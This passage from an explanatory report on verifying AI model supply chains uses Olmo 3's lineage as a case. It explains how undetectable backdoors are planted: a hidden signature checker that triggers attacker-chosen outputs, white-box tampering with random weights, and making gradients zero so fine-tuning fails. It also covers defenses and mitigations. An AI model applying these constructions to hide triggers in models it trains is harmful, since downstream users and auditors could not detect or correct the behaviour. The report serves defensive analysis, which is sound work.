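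An embedded evaluator could examine the training data of a closed teacher like GPT-4.1 if the agreement allowed it. METR now works inside two companies, though confidentiality would presumably limit how much it could combine what it learns at each. To fill the gaps in Olmo 3's record, an evaluator would also need access to Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A regulator could compel several companies at once, but these teachers come from both the United States and China, and EU disclosure rules exempt most people who modify models.

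The Hugging Face hub may soon belong to Nvidia, one of the parties it hosts. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced an agreed price of $12.93 billion and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026), Nvidia calls itself the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

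If the purchase is completed, Nvidia would run the hub, supply many of its upstream items (including some of Olmo 3's) and make the chips behind some hardware attestations. It could then see more of the chain, but still couldn't see inside a rival's training run. Users would also have to trust Nvidia to police its own uploads as strictly as everyone else's.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

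Full access to a model's files would not be enough for verification either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The results cover two settings, both involving classifiers that answer yes or no, such as one that approves or rejects loans.

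In the first, called black-box, the tester can query the model but not look inside. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a checker to the model that treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the requested loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

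Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature. This construction works for any classifier as long as one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even someone who can read the weights can't find a triggering input, although they might spot the signature checker, which the basic construction doesn't hide.

The second setting, called white-box, is more alarming because the tester sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. Here the proof covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of them computes

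h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The g_i and b_i are random, and training sets only the w_i. The attacker picks a secret list k and draws the g_i so that ⟨g_i, k⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The total reverses too, so that, apart from small errors,

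h(x + k) = −h(x)

To anyone without k, the g_i look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the difference is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no computer can solve efficiently. The proof for the other kind of network instead assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern planted in noisy data.

In the white-box attack, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then trigger the backdoor themselves. With the signature construction, seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

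Neither white-box proof covers a modern language model, whose training adjusts many layers. Whether such a backdoor could survive that training is an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues do show that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but whose gradient is zero whatever the loss, so gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change it. A developer who fine-tuned such a model would see no improvement and would surely wonder why. A subtler attacker could protect only the signature checker from gradient descent, and most natural versions of the checker already resist it.

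A proof of training would not by itself expose the white-box attack, because the attacker runs the right program on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. The verifier would have to supply those numbers, demand proof that they were random, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. An auditor who repeated a run with the developer's own random numbers would reproduce any backdoor hidden in them. New random numbers would avoid that but produce a different model, and that model would be weak evidence about the original weights.

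### What poisoned data alone can't hide

An attacker who controls only a dataset has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker uses m examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognizing triggers, and the model applies the rule with an error rate of at most ε. A defender who also has m labeled examples can run the same training program and will usually get a model whose error rate is also at most ε. The attacker therefore can't teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

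The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which the firm using E lacks. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key. Still, it distinguishes whoever trains C, who can use cryptography against the firm by tampering with weights or random numbers, from someone who only mislabels records in S, who can't.

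### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to defend against backdoors without knowing whether a model has any. The methods query a suspect model on random inputs and combine its answers into one that an attacker can't control, or can control only within a small margin. They don't need the model's weights.

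The simplest case is a quantity that depends on the inputs in a straight line, at least approximately. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, at distances t and t′, and asks the model for its predictions y and y′. The prediction for x* is then

y* = (t′y − ty′) / (t′ − t)

If the model predicts 11 at distance 4 and 13 at distance 5, y* is 5 × 11 − 4 × 13 = 3. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at x*, but the defender never queries the model there. Because the model is accurate for most random points, the defender repeats the calculation with new points and takes the median. The defender has to sample the points carefully, because choosing them evenly along the line would favor some regions over others.

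This reduces accuracy. If the first prediction had been 11.1 instead of 11, y* would have been 3.5, so an error of 0.1 becomes one of 0.5. In general, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. With 1,000 variables, the basic guarantee requires the model's usual errors to be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the result. A refined version does somewhat better if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

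Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For the latter, they can produce a whole clean model rather than one safe answer at a time. In every case, the defender must know something about the true relationship between inputs and labels, and the attacker must not control that relationship. A modest random sample is enough for the defender to check the model's average accuracy, but the assumption about the true labels may be harder to test. The method must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the suspect one.

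A firm might meet these conditions with a simple pricing model, but it can't with E, because nobody has a comparably simple formula for the right answer to an arbitrary question.

### Doing without full verification

Nobody can verify the whole chain, but a firm may not need to. It could instead test the finished model, retrain it, or compare it with models that others made independently.

Testing works well for faults that appear in ordinary use. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below 0.1%, whatever happened upstream. The test covers many effects of contamination and any bad behavior that doesn't need a rare trigger, provided the tester recognizes a failure. It doesn't cover backdoors, but the firm can reduce the risk from them by controlling who writes the inputs. A model that summarizes the firm's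 own invoices is harder for an attacker to trigger than one that reads strangers' loan applications, though a trigger could also be something ordinary, such as a date.

Retraining from scratch protects against a malicious trainer but not against problems in the training data. Someone who spent $2.75 million repeating Olmo 3's training would still be using text generated by GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but in Zhan and colleagues' experiments it only partly removed the backdoor.

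A developer can also replace a teacher. AI2 did this for legal reasons when it wanted to use SwallowMath, a dataset that Meta's Llama models had rewritten and whose license had extra restrictions. It had Qwen3 rewrite the same source text using the same instructions. In short training runs, the new version raised scores on the MATH benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. A similar replacement for programming data did worse at first, adding 5.0 points on HumanEval instead of 10.3, but added 13.5 in a longer run with more data. Replacing a teacher is therefore practical, at least for parts of a dataset, but the developer still has to trust the new teacher.

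Comparing models is the best of the three ideas against a fault in a single chain, because an attacker who compromised one model would probably not have compromised the other. It works best for questions with one right answer, since two good models may word a summary differently. It also depends on the models' faults being independent. If each model is wrong on 1% of questions, independently of the other, both will be wrong on only 0.01%. If half of each model's errors come from a shared teacher and fall on the same questions, both will be wrong on at least 0.5%.

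Qwen3 wrote some of Olmo 3's midtraining data, supplied the preferred answers in its preference training and judged some of its answers during reinforcement learning. The two might still seem like a suitable pair, since they come from different organizations and AI2 trained Olmo 3's base model from scratch. A test of weights should also find them unrelated. The firm would know about Qwen3's role only because AI2 recorded it, so the firm needs good lineage records even to choose two independent models.
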